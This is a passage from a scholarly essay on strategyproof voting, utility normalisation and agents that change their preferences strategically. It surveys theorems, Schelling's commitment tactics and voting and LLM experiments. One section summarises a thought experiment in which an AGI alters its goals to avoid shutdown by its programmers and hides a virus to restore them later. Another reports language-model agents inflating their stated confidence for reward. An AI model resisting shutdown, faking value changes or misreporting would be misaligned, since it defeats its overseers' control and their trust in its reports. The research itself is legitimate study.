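The argument depends on near-ties. If unequal utilities must differ by at least some amount η, a strategyproof rule can give M some chance of winning. Dutta and colleagues give such a rule for two agents and three outcomes. Provided that both agents rank M second and value it at 0.5 or more, M can win with a probability of up to η/(1 + η), which shrinks towards zero as η does. With η = 0.2, the maximum is one in six. Agents who value M at 0.8 and each other's favourite at 0 then get an expected utility of 0.55, compared with 0.5 under random dictatorship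 and 0.8 if M won for certain.

A group can also use strength of preference if it gives up unanimity. Ehlers and colleagues describe a lottery for one agent, which a group could apply to a randomly chosen member. If the agent values the middle of three outcomes at θ, the lottery gives the outcomes the following chances.

| Outcome | Chance | Chance if θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1/2 − θ²/4 | 0.34 |
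| Middle | θ/2 | 0.40 |
| Worst | 1/2 − θ/2 + θ²/4 | 0.26 |

An agent that reports t instead of θ loses (θ − t)²/4, so honesty is strictly best. Raising the middle outcome's score shifts probability to it from both the favourite and the worst outcome, and at the honest score a tiny change neither helps nor hurts the agent. This is possible only if the worst outcome has some probability to shift, so its probability is always at least a quarter, even if everybody agrees that it is the worst.

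### What random dictatorship costs

In the four-outcome example, random dictatorship gives each agent 0.2 less than the 0.8 they would get from M. The loss can be far greater. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share a second choice. Random dictatorship never picks that second choice. If every voter values it at 0.9 and the other voters' favourites at 0, each gets 0.001 on average instead of 0.9.

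Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, range-normalise everyone's utilities, then compare strategyproof rules by the share of the highest possible total utility that each can guarantee. They find these shares for three outcomes and many agents.

| Strategyproof rule | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Pick an outcome at random | 1/3 |
| Random dictatorship | About 1/2 |
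| Vote between two random outcomes | About 1/2 |
| Best rule that uses only rankings | Between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| Best rule found that uses utilities | More than 0.660 |

The rule in the last row mixes random dictatorship with a lottery that, like the one above, depends on the score of the middle outcome. So using utilities helps a little, but only under rules that can reject an outcome everyone ranks first. No strategyproof rule can guarantee 94 per cent of the highest total. These figures are for the worst case, and random dictatorship does better in our example, achieving 75 per cent. But its guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of outcomes, m, grows.

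In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong states without proof that no Pareto-efficient normalisation is immune to lying unless it is dictatorial. If the method picks a single outcome, this follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the method can pick a lottery, it follows from Hylland's theorem, provided that "Pareto-efficient" means that no other lottery would be better for everyone. Only random dictatorships, which choose the dictator by lot, respect unanimity without rewarding lies. If two or more agents have a chance of being chosen, they might all prefer a compromise to the draw, so only a single permanent dictator meets this standard of efficiency. If "Pareto-efficient" means only that the method never picks an outcome when everyone prefers another, random dictatorship is efficient and Armstrong's statement would be false.

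### How often would a lie pay?

The theorems don't show how often someone could gain by lying, how much they would gain, or how easy it is to find a lie that works. The gains in Smith's simulated elections were tiny.

For rules that use rankings, mathematicians have found lower limits on how often lying can pay. They assume that every combination of rankings is equally likely, which is rarely true of real voters. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, prove that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, consider rules that treat all outcomes alike and have q outcomes, where q is at least four, and n voters. The probability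 that some voter can profit from a lie is at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ q³⁰),

where ε measures how far the rule is from the nearest dictatorship. With ten voters and four outcomes, this is less than one in 10²⁵, so it hardly shows that manipulation is common. But it does bear on an idea for preventing manipulation, which is to choose a rule for which working out a profitable lie takes an impractical amount of computation. The limit falls as a power of n and q rather than exponentially, and from this Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational difficulty can't hide manipulation completely.

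*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) drops the condition that the rule treat all outcomes alike. The proof needs only lies that reorder four neighbouring outcomes in a voter's ranking, so a voter need not search through every possible ranking. The resulting limit is even smaller, with n⁶⁷ in the denominator.

### When some preferences are impossible

With only two outcomes, majority vote is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the outcome the voter likes less. It also picks the outcome with the highest total utility after range normalisation, since every voter scores one outcome 1 and the other 0. However, Ehlers and colleagues show that a strategyproof rule for two outcomes must give an agent the same lottery whether its preference is strong or weak.

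With more outcomes, a rule can be immune to false reports if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. The outcomes then lie on a line, and each agent has a favourite point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. The group can choose the median favourite. Suppose five people want their office at 17, 18, 20, 21 and 24 degrees. The median is 20. If the person who wants 24 claims to want 40, the median is still 20, and that person can only lower it, by claiming to want less than 20. But the average would rise from 20 to 23.2 if that person claimed to want 40.

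The four-outcome example fits this pattern. If we put the outcomes in the order A, M, B, D, each agent's utility falls as we move away from its favourite. With two agents there is no middle favourite, but the group can add a fixed vote for M. The median of A, M and B is M, so each agent gets 0.8, and neither can gain by lying.

However, the median rule uses only the agents' favourites, and Hervé Moulin proved in the early 1980s that a strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences can't use anything more. If both agents valued M at only 0.3, M would still win, although a coin toss between A and B would be worth 0.6 to each. Agents may also gain by lying if their preferences aren't single-peaked. If agent 1 liked A best, B second and M least, it would gain by naming B as its favourite, since B would then win instead of M.

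Lederer restricts agents' utilities rather than their rankings. One of his rules picks an outcome with certainty if all but k agents rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. An agent has no reason to lie if the gap between its best and second-best outcomes is at least k times the gap between its second-best and worst.

For example, suppose there are 100 agents, k is 10 and 89 agents favour A. You favour C, value A second and place no value on the options the other ten favour. If you are honest, A has an 89 per cent chance of winning and C has a 1 per cent chance. If you claim to favour A, it is certain to win. Lying therefore benefits you if you value A more than 1/11 as much as C.

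So this rule is immune to false reports only when agents care about little besides their favourite outcome. Lederer also proves a limit on strategyproof rules when agents are nearly indifferent between their top two outcomes. If such a rule never picks an outcome when everyone prefers another, it can't guarantee an outcome a much greater chance of winning than the share of agents who rank it first.

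### Honesty given one's beliefs

Under a weaker standard, honesty need only be an agent's best choice on average, given what it believes about the others. Variance normalisation meets this standard when agents know nothing about one another's utilities and agree on the probabilities of the outcomes.

For rules that use rankings, the weaker standard often doesn't help. In *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, Halpern, Li and Procaccia recount Majumdar and Sen's result that if voters think the others' rankings are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still holds for most such distributions. Many rules do reward honesty if all rankings are equally likely, but a slight change to the probabilities restores the impossibility.

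But independence is a strange belief for a voter to hold, because in a large election it would make the voter almost certain of every candidate's share of the vote. Voters may also think that others are likely to agree with them, so Halpern and colleagues study voters who expect their own favourite to do well. Suppose such a voter's favourite is A. The voter learns that either A or a rival, B, has 40 votes and the other has 35, and also learns every other candidate's total. The voter must then think it at least as likely that A has 40 votes as that B does.

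Under these beliefs, honesty is best in a plurality election, where each voter names one candidate and the most popular wins. A voter who prefers A could gain by voting for B if B were in a close race and A were far behind, but the voter thinks the reverse at least as likely. The condition holds under several standard models in which voters' rankings are noisy copies of one true ranking. One is the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Among rules that give fixed points for each place in a ranking, plurality is the only one that always makes honesty best under such beliefs once there are enough voters. The Borda count, which with three candidates gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, fails however many voters there are.

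Small-party supporters who have read the polls don't hold such beliefs and may well vote for someone else. Plurality also gives nothing to a compromise that nobody ranks first, so our two agents do no better under it than under random dictatorship.

Another impossibility result applies to rules that take utilities as input. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) proves that only a dictatorship is both efficient and makes honest reporting best for each agent given their beliefs, even if those beliefs are correlated. The theorem assumes that each agent's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that any combination of payoffs is possible. A rule is efficient here if no other rule would give every agent at least as high an expected payoff and some agent a higher one, averaging over all the preferences the agents might have.

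An efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs, with weights that don't depend on the reports. An agent whose payoffs run from 0.4 to 0.6 can then gain influence by reporting 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. Range and variance normalisation remove this advantage by rescaling every report. They aren't efficient by Kikuchi and Koriyama's standard, because they give an agent that cares little about the decision as much weight as one that cares a lot. So variance normalisation can reward honesty among uninformed agents without contradicting the theorem.

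## If false reports are impossible, will agents change what they want?

Suppose that instead of asking agents for their utility functions, the aggregator reads them directly, perhaps by inspecting a program's code, so nobody can lie to it. Abram Demski points out in *Comparing Utilities* (2020) that under range normalisation, the incentive to lie then becomes an incentive to acquire the preferences one would have claimed. An agent that would have reported 1 for everything above its threshold and 0 for everything below now has a reason to actually value outcomes that way. Demski tentatively suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking might be real-life examples.

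An agent deciding whether to change its utility function can judge the change only by its effects, as measured by its current utility function. The aggregator will receive different utilities and may choose an outcome that the agent currently prefers. But the agent will also use the new utility function when it makes decisions alone, and some of those decisions will be worse by the standard of its current one. The change is worthwhile if the expected gain from the aggregator's choice exceeds the expected loss from the agent's own decisions.

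Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an agent can serve its present goals by changing them, because others respond to the change itself. Acting differently while keeping the old utility function would not bring the same benefit if an aggregator reads utility functions, because it would detect the old one.

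### When the change pays

In the earlier example, agent 1's utilities for A, M, B and D are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and agent 2's are 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 0. If agent 1 comes to value only A, the group switches from M to A, and agent 1 gains 0.2 by its old utility function.

Now suppose that agent 1 also makes some decisions alone, with only M, B and D available. It used to choose M. The altered agent doesn't care which it gets, and if it picks at random, it averages 0.33 by the old standard, a loss of 0.47. If all its decisions are of these two kinds, the change leaves it better off by that standard only if the group makes more than 70 per cent of them.

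Agent 1 loses less from a subtler change. If its utilities become 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, A still wins. The altered agent ranks the four outcomes as before, so it chooses badly only when it has to weigh risks. Suppose it must choose between M for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and D otherwise. It used to prefer the gamble when p was above 0.8, and now prefers it when p is above 0.3. The last column of the table shows the average loss if p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

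| Agent 1's new utilities for A, M, B, D | Gain per group decision | Loss when choosing alone among M, B and D | Average loss when choosing alone between M and a gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Too small a change leaves an agent worse off than no change. A can win only if Agent 1's utility for M falls below 0.4, so the agent in the top row takes bad gambles and gains nothing in return. An agent that could lie would avoid all these losses, since it could report one utility function and act on another.

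Self-modification is also harder to undo than lying. If both agents come to value only their favourites, the result is a coin toss between A and B. Two liars could agree to be honest and go back to M. The altered agents would refuse, because M is now worth 0 to them and the coin toss is worth 0.5.

### Schelling's strategic moves

Economists studied this kind of manoeuvre long before anyone considered reading utility functions from code. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants to convince the seller that he won't go above $16,000. True claims are easier to prove than false ones, so Schelling's advice is to make the claim true. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. If he bought the house for $17,000, he would lose the bet and end up $2,000 worse off than if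 he hadn't bought it. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000, so the buyer never has to pay the forfeit. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have worked.

If the buyer wants the house because it is near his business, he could also make the claim true by moving the business. Schelling notes that this would gain him nothing, since he would pay $4,000 less for a house worth $4,000 less to him. Suppose instead that the buyer values the garden at $4,000 and manages to stop liking it. He has bought a $20,000 house for $16,000 according to his old tastes, but has paid exactly what it is worth according to his new ones.

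The bet is vulnerable because the seller can look for the third party and pay them to release the buyer. If the buyer changes his tastes instead, there is nobody to pay off, but the change may be harder to prove, and Schelling stresses that a commitment is useless unless the other side can see it. Commitments are also dangerous if both sides can make them. If the buyer posts a letter binding himself to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller posts one binding himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

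In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) treats commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to its own choices, and asks how large the penalty must be. In one of his games, one player needs a penalty of about 3 to make its threat believable and the other needs about 4. If the only penalty available is smaller than 3, neither can make a believable threat. If it is larger than 4, whoever threatens first wins. If it is between 3 and 4, the player who needs the larger penalty loses because it can't make its threat believable.

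An agent can also hand the decision to somebody with different preferences. A motorist's insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. In the four-outcome example, agent 1 could send a delegate who cares only about A. Agent 1 would gain the same 0.2 and could still use its own utility function when deciding alone. This works only if the aggregator reads the delegate's preferences instead of agent 1's, so a scheme that reads preferences directly also needs to establish whose preferences it is reading.

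Negotiators sometimes change the preferences of the people they represent. Schelling describes union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 and want $2. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less. The officials then can't accept $1.60 without losing control of the union, and management knows it.

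### Preferences that evolve because others can see them

Evolution might favour the same strategy even if nobody chooses it. Economists model this by letting each player act on one utility function while a different quantity, its fitness, determines how many descendants it has. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reviews these models and takes its main example from a 1998 paper by Bester and Güth. In that example, two players each choose how much effort to make, and each player's effort makes the other's more productive.

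Suppose a player's fitness is its own effort multiplied by (12 + half its partner's effort − its own effort). Two selfish players each choose an effort of 8 and get a fitness of 64. If one of them also cares about its partner's fitness, a third as much as its own, it will work harder, and a partner who knows this gains by working harder too. The table shows a player's own fitness, where altruists give their partner's fitness this same one-third weight.

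| Player | With a selfish partner | With an altruistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Altruistic | 64.3 | 67.5 |

The altruist scores higher with either partner, even though we count only its own fitness. Possajennikov proved in 2000 that only one degree of concern for others, here one third, is evolutionarily stable in this game. When effort harms the partner instead, the stable preference is spite, and two spiteful players both do worse than two selfish ones.

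The result depends on players being able to see each other's preferences. If a selfish partner doesn't know that it has met an altruist, it still chooses 8. The altruist then chooses 8.67 and scores 63.6, less than it would have scored if it were selfish. A selfish player hidden among altruists scores 68.1 to their 67.5, so selfishness spreads.

Players must also respond to the preferences they see. *Evolutionary Stability* shows that if some players can commit to a fixed action whatever their partner wants, altruism is no longer the only stable result, and a population that plays selfishly can also persist. An aggregator that reads everyone's utility function satisfies both conditions, because it sees the preferences and its rule requires it to respond to them.

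### An AI that changes its goals under pressure

Miller and colleagues apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the range of human abilities. They expect an AGI to change its utility function mainly when it cares how other agents treat it, those agents can at least partly observe its utility function, and it expects the change to be an improvement by its current standards.

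In their opening story, an AGI wants only to make paperclips, but its programmers are worried and might switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it, since it could break the promise as soon as it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give their wishes half the weight. It now cares less about paperclips but expects to make more of them than if the programmers switched it off.

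An AGI could also change its values to help it bargain or deal with enemies. When splitting $100 with another agent, it could give itself a strong aversion to receiving less than $80, which would make the cliff lie from the bargaining examples true. A paperclip maximiser could make itself hate green paperclips and let its enemies know. They would then make green paperclips to hurt it, producing more of the paperclips it originally wanted.

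An AGI would rather fake such a change, because an altered self will sometimes act against its old goals. The other AGIs know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. They might inspect its code, or all the AGIs might submit to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Even then, an AGI could hide a virus that later restores its original goals. Its altered self would not want them back, so it would spend resources searching for the virus.

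The preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also considers what happens when many AGIs compete for resources they need to survive. Suppose an AGI gets more resources the more weight its utility function gives to influencing others, for instance by being a loyal ally. If AGIs that fall slightly behind die out, and the AGIs can't agree on a limit, this weight approaches 100 per cent and almost nothing remains of their original goals. The preprint states that an AGI in this position will abandon its original goals, while the published version adds the qualifier "under certain plausible conditions".

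The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Miller and colleagues argue that this fails in some environments, because a more intelligent AGI would understand game theory better and so would choose different changes to its own goals. They support this argument with thought experiments, and it applies only to an AGI that can rewrite its goals precisely and predict how others will react.

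### The penalty on altruism

Agents may also gain by caring less about each other. In Demski's example, one of five siblings, Primus, gives each of the others' utility functions a weight of 0.2, while the other four give each sibling's a weight of 0.1. The siblings' utilities depend on each other, so we have to solve for all five at once. Demski observes that the others then give Primus's personal wishes less weight than anyone else's.

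The size of this effect depends on how the utilities are scaled. Suppose each sibling has a weight of 1 to distribute. Primus keeps 0.2 for personal wishes and gives 0.8 to the others, while each of the others keeps 0.6. After we account for everyone's concern for everyone else, Secundus gives 11 per cent of its weight to Tertius's personal wishes but only 3 per cent to Primus's. The table shows the result when the family adds all five utility functions, and how it would change if Primus cared less about the others.

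| Weight Primus gives each sibling | Share of Primus's personal wishes in the total | Share of each other sibling's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (at present) | 7% | 23% |
| 0.1 (like the others) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.08 | 23% | 19% |
| 0 | 31% | 17% |

A reader of Demski's essay replied that the family is right to give Primus's wishes less weight. Primus already benefits when the siblings do well, so a group that wants to satisfy everyone has less reason to help Primus directly. The reader also argued that if you care about somebody's preferences, you should care about the people they care about. In the reader's view, bad incentives are a matter for the agents' decision theory and shouldn't affect how a group counts preferences.

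Demski agreed that ignoring a person's concern for others fails to respect their preferences, but he was mainly worried about the incentives. He thinks of utilitarianism as a coalition and wants its rules to be fair to the agent that existed "before" altruism and chose to take on everyone else's utility function. Under the existing rule, a perfectly selfish member gets help from everyone without helping anyone.

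The incentive remains even if we grant that altruists gain satisfaction from the satisfaction of others. In Primus's present utility function, which includes its concern for its siblings, Primus's personal wishes have 23 per cent of the weight and each sibling's have 19 per cent. Primus could make the family maximise exactly its present function by cutting its concern for each sibling to about 0.08. It would therefore choose to become less altruistic, partly out of concern for its siblings' welfare.

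As a remedy, Demski tentatively proposes counting only the personal wishes of the people one cares about, not their concern for others. Secundus would then give Primus and Tertius equal weight. Primus's share of the family total would rise from 7 to 12 per cent, and the remaining gap would be due to Primus's own generosity.

A similar problem arises when a coalition grows one member at a time. If it averages its utility function with each newcomer's, the fourth member to join gets half the weight, the third gets a quarter, and the first two get an eighth each, so everybody would like to join last. The coalition can fix this by taking a fresh average over all its members whenever somebody joins, so that each of the four gets a quarter. But if the newcomer already gives half its weight to the three existing members, its personal wishes get only an eighth of the total, while theirs get 29 per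 cent each. If it had stayed selfish until it joined, its wishes would have got a quarter.

The reader thought the time of joining would matter less if the coalition used people's extrapolated volition (roughly, what they would want after ideal reflection), since that should stay much the same. Agents would then gain little by changing their preferences strategically. The reader agreed that a coalition should reward agents for choosing to care about it as a means to their own ends, but saw no reason to reward those who value it for its own sake.

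### Do agents protect their goals?

Many writers on AI expect capable agents to keep their goals. A paperclip maximiser would judge a switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep its old goal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* gives the example of a pill that would make you want to murder people. You might enjoy the murders afterwards, but you would refuse the pill because the murders are bad by your present values.

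This argument uses the same test as the argument for self-modification, so its conclusion depends on the circumstances. An agent has nothing to gain by changing its preferences if nobody can see the change, or if it is so powerful that it need not care how others treat it. One voter among millions is in much the same position, because altered preferences would hardly ever change the result of an election, but the voter would have to live with them every day. In a small group whose members decide most things together, the gain could easily be larger than the loss. Some agents may also care directly about keeping their present values, which gives them another reason not to change.

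Agents may protect their goals less if their preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. *Why Not Subagents* argues that such an agent can adopt more complete preferences and do strictly better, as judged by its original preferences. This benefit doesn't depend on how anyone else responds to the change.

An agent that expects several such choices in a row also has reason to be cautious. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser forming an alliance in which each gives half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both agree, because under their new, mixed utility functions the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips they would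 lose. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each of the two changes it accepted was an improvement by its values at the time.

The paperclip maximiser could have prevented this by including in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. But an ally wants to know that the new preferences will last. If the paperclip maximiser's old goals still determine which changes it will accept, the thumbtack maximiser has less reason to trust it.

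## Do people and AI agents distort their reports in practice?

French voters who score presidential candidates mostly don't give the all-or-nothing marks that are optimal in theory. For *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) invited people who had just voted in the first round of the 2017 election to fill in an experimental ballot. At two polling stations in Hérouville, Normandy, 661 people did so, 56 per cent of those who had voted. They scored eleven candidates on a randomly assigned scale of 0 to 3 or 0 to 5, and the candidate with the highest total would win.

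| Share of ballots that | Scale of 0 to 3 | Scale of 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only top and bottom marks | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Gave only top and bottom marks to the five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Used the full range of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The second row is the fairer test, because a strategic voter loses nothing by giving a middling mark to a candidate who has no chance of winning. Even these figures may overstate strategic voting, because an honest voter who strongly likes two candidates and strongly dislikes the rest would also give only extreme marks.

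In the third row, a sixth of voters on the shorter scale and a third on the longer one made a simpler mistake by not giving even their favourite the top mark. A voter whose marks run only from 0 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 5 has at most 60 per cent of the influence of one who uses the whole scale. Baujard and colleagues consider this a drawback of long scales, which give more weight to people who vote strategically. Range normalisation would fix this by stretching every ballot to cover the whole scale, but it would not restore the influence that voters lose by giving middling marks.

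Many voters seem to mark candidates as a teacher marks essays, giving full marks only to those who have earned them. In a similar experiment in 2012, 2,340 of 4,319 invited voters took part. Some of them scored ten candidates from 0 to 20, the scale that French schools use. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, report that 41.8 per cent of these marks were 0, counting blanks as 0, and only 2.9 per cent were 20. The most common mark in between was 10.

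The labels on the scale also affected how people voted. In Strasbourg in 2017, some voters used the marks 0, 1 and 2 and others used −1, 0 and 1. The two scales are strategically identical, and a blank counted as the lowest mark on both. But Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew, averaged 0.14 above the lowest mark on the first scale and 0.37 above it on the second, apparently because people don't like to give a negative mark to someone they don't know. Marine Le Pen's average was nearly the same on both. Normalisation can't correct a shift that differs between candidates, since it removes only a constant that a voter adds to every candidate's score.

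None of these ballots counted towards the real result, and everyone who filled one in was a volunteer. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted such a rule, because parties and the media would discuss how to use it.

The experiments also give a rough idea of what a group would lose if everybody gave only the highest or lowest score, because each participant also filled in a 0-or-1 approval ballot. In Hérouville, Jean-Luc Mélenchon came first on the approval ballots and on both longer scales. In 2012, after the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national vote, François Hollande came first on all four scales. Nicolas Sarkozy came second on the approval ballots but fourth on the scale of 0 to 20. The same candidates would therefore probably have won with all-or-nothing scores, though strategic voters might have approved different candidates than these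 participants did.

### Elections with money at stake

In a laboratory, researchers can pay participants according to which option wins, so they know what an honest vote would be. *La question du vote* (Igersheim, Baujard and Laslier, 2016) reviews several such experiments. In one, by Kube and Puppe, groups of three ranked options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* under the points-based Borda count. If everyone was honest, *b* won. One member of each group liked *a* best and *b* second, knew what the other two wanted, and could make option *a* win by ranking *b* last.

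Only 31 per cent of these informed members voted honestly, compared with 75 per cent of the others. But most of those who misreported did not find the profitable lie. When informed members knew the others' preferences but not their votes, just 13 per cent used it. About 60 per cent submitted a ranking that was neither honest nor the profitable lie. Half of these put b first, giving up on their favourite to make sure of their second choice, which is the opposite of flattening. When informed members could also see how the others had voted, about half used the profitable lie. Each version of the experiment had only 36 participants.

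Behue, Favardin and Lepelley gave everyone full information and repeated each election several times. The table shows how often the winner was the candidate who would have won with honest votes. Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most one-on-one contests.

| | Borda count | Plurality | Copeland's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter can gain by lying and nobody can respond | 41% | 50% | 30% |
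| A second voter can respond with another lie | 71% | 95% | 85% |

When nobody could respond, the option that would have won under honest reports lost at least half the time. The second row resembles the earlier example where both agents flattened their utilities and still got the compromise, because a second false report can cancel the effect of the first.

People come closer to the best strategy when it is easy to work out. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* reports on elections in which participants and candidates had positions on a line and participants earned more the closer the winner was to them. Rational choice theory predicted participants' approval ballots very well. According to Igersheim and colleagues, participants decided whether to approve a candidate by comparing that candidate with the most likely winner, which is close to Smith's threshold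 rule. The theory did poorly for two-round elections, where the best strategy is harder to work out and participants used rules of thumb instead.

Paying participants may also make the labels on a scale matter less. *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* compares paid laboratory elections with the 2012 field experiment and finds that people used the different scales in similar ways only in the laboratory.

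### Choosing courses at Harvard

Students at Harvard Business School had more at stake, because their reports decided which courses they took. Budish and Cantillon (2012), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, compared the rankings students submitted with their true preferences. The school allocated places by a draft. A computer put the students in random order and gave each one the highest-ranked course on their list that still had room. It then reversed the order for the second course, and so on.

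Suppose two students take two courses each, every course has one place, and the students value the courses as follows.

| | Art | Finance | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

If student 1 goes first and both are honest, student 1 gets art and law, worth 10, and student 2 gets finance and history, worth 14. But student 2 doesn't want art, so student 1 can safely list finance first. Student 2 then takes history and law, and art is still free on student 1's next turn. Student 1 gains 4 and student 2 loses 7.

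Budish and Cantillon (2011) prove in their web appendix that a student takes little risk by moving an unpopular course down the list. The student gets either the same courses as before or one more of the courses that moved up, in exchange for one from further down. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, they found that students did overstate their preference for popular courses, which made those courses more crowded. They also argue that the incentive remains when there are many students, because each student's list always affects their own timetable, unlike a single vote in a large election.

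Budish and Cantillon conclude that these false rankings significantly harmed the students. The students were still better off than they would have been under random serial dictatorship, a strategyproof rule that lets each student in turn choose a whole timetable. In the example, if student 1 went first under that rule, they would honestly take art and finance, leaving student 2 with history and law, just as when student 1 lied in the draft.

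### A voter who subtracted two

Some profitable distortions are so obscure that hardly anybody uses them. In its 2018 Review, the online forum LessWrong asked users to vote on the best posts of that year. Voting was quadratic, so a score of x used x² points, and each voter had 500. Only the differences between a voter's scores affected the ranking of the posts, but the number of points used depended on how far each score was from 0.

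Suppose there are 50 posts and a voter gives five of them a 10 and the rest a 0, which uses all 500 points. Scores of 9 for the five and −1 for the other 45 have the same effect on the ranking but use only 450 points. The voter could use the remaining 50 to widen the gap between the two groups by about 5 per cent.

One voter noticed this and subtracted 2 from all their scores. They had a second reason: they had written a nominated post, which they could not vote for but could help by marking down its rivals. They thought a larger cut would have been in their selfish interest, but didn't want to take too much advantage. They doubted anybody else had done the same, because the average score was well above 0. About ten voters didn't even spend all their points. If the rule had limited the variance of each voter's scores instead of the sum of their squares, subtracting 2 would have gained nothing.

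### Language models that state their confidence

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models exaggerate when a known rule rewards it. Six AI agents each had a search result and stated the probability that it was relevant to a query, and the rule selected the two agents with the highest reports. The agents reported confidence rather than utility. The incentive to exaggerate is similar, but nobody can later check a utility the way one can check whether a search result was relevant.

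The six agents ran on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two agents on each model. For each of 200 queries, the researchers kept the agents' results and evidence fixed and asked them to report their confidence again under three sets of payoffs, which gave 1,200 reports per set. The last column covers the agents whose original report was too low for selection.

| Payoffs | Average rise over neutral | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
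|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 0 | 0% |
| Reward for selection | 0.218 (95% CI 0.196 to 0.249) | 95.8% |
| Reward for selection, plus a score for accuracy | 0.070 (95% CI 0.053 to 0.088) | 51.6% |

The accuracy score was a proper scoring rule, so an agent that cares only about its score does best by reporting honestly. Under the rule in this experiment, overstating one's confidence by d worsens the score by d² on average. An exaggeration of 0.1 therefore worsens it by only 0.01, and an agent just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating if selection is worth more than that.

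In a second test, the agents could see their rivals' reports and use a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report. When they were rewarded for both selection and accuracy, 78.3 per cent of their reports had the highest expected payoff available, and 75.3 per cent of eligible agents exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff. Under two other sets of payoffs that made honesty the best choice, only 2.1 and 0.8 per cent crossed it.

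To estimate how much strategic reporting could harm the group, Zhou and colleagues replaced the models' own choices with a program that always submits the most profitable report. With rewards for both selection and accuracy, the quality of the top five search results fell from 0.453 to 0.328 on a scale of 0 to 1. This drop reflects perfectly strategic reporting, and the models were less consistently strategic when they chose their own reports.

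### Do models act on their own preferences?

In that experiment the researchers supplied the payoffs, so it doesn't show whether a model would misreport to get an outcome that it itself prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give some reason to doubt that one would. They had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. These functions correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had set aside for testing.

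The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. The researchers collected 8,400 pairs of pieces, with one piece in each pair written for an outcome that the model ranked high and the other for an outcome that it ranked low. Other language models judged the pairs without seeing the promises. They chose the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95% CI 48.7 to 53.6), which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

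The models were able to write better, since telling them directly to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent stated preferences are not evidence that it will work towards them.

However, neither study asked models to report their utilities to an aggregation rule. A model might raise a reported utility to get an outcome even if it wouldn't write a better essay to get it.

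### How often agents act on the incentive

People use the best distortion much less often than the theory assumes. Fewer than one in five French voters gave the major candidates only extreme marks, and even informed participants in the laboratory often chose a distortion that wasn't the best one. People use the best distortion more often when they can see the other votes or when the calculation is easy. Language models nearly always exaggerated when the researchers explicitly described a reward for it and set no penalty.

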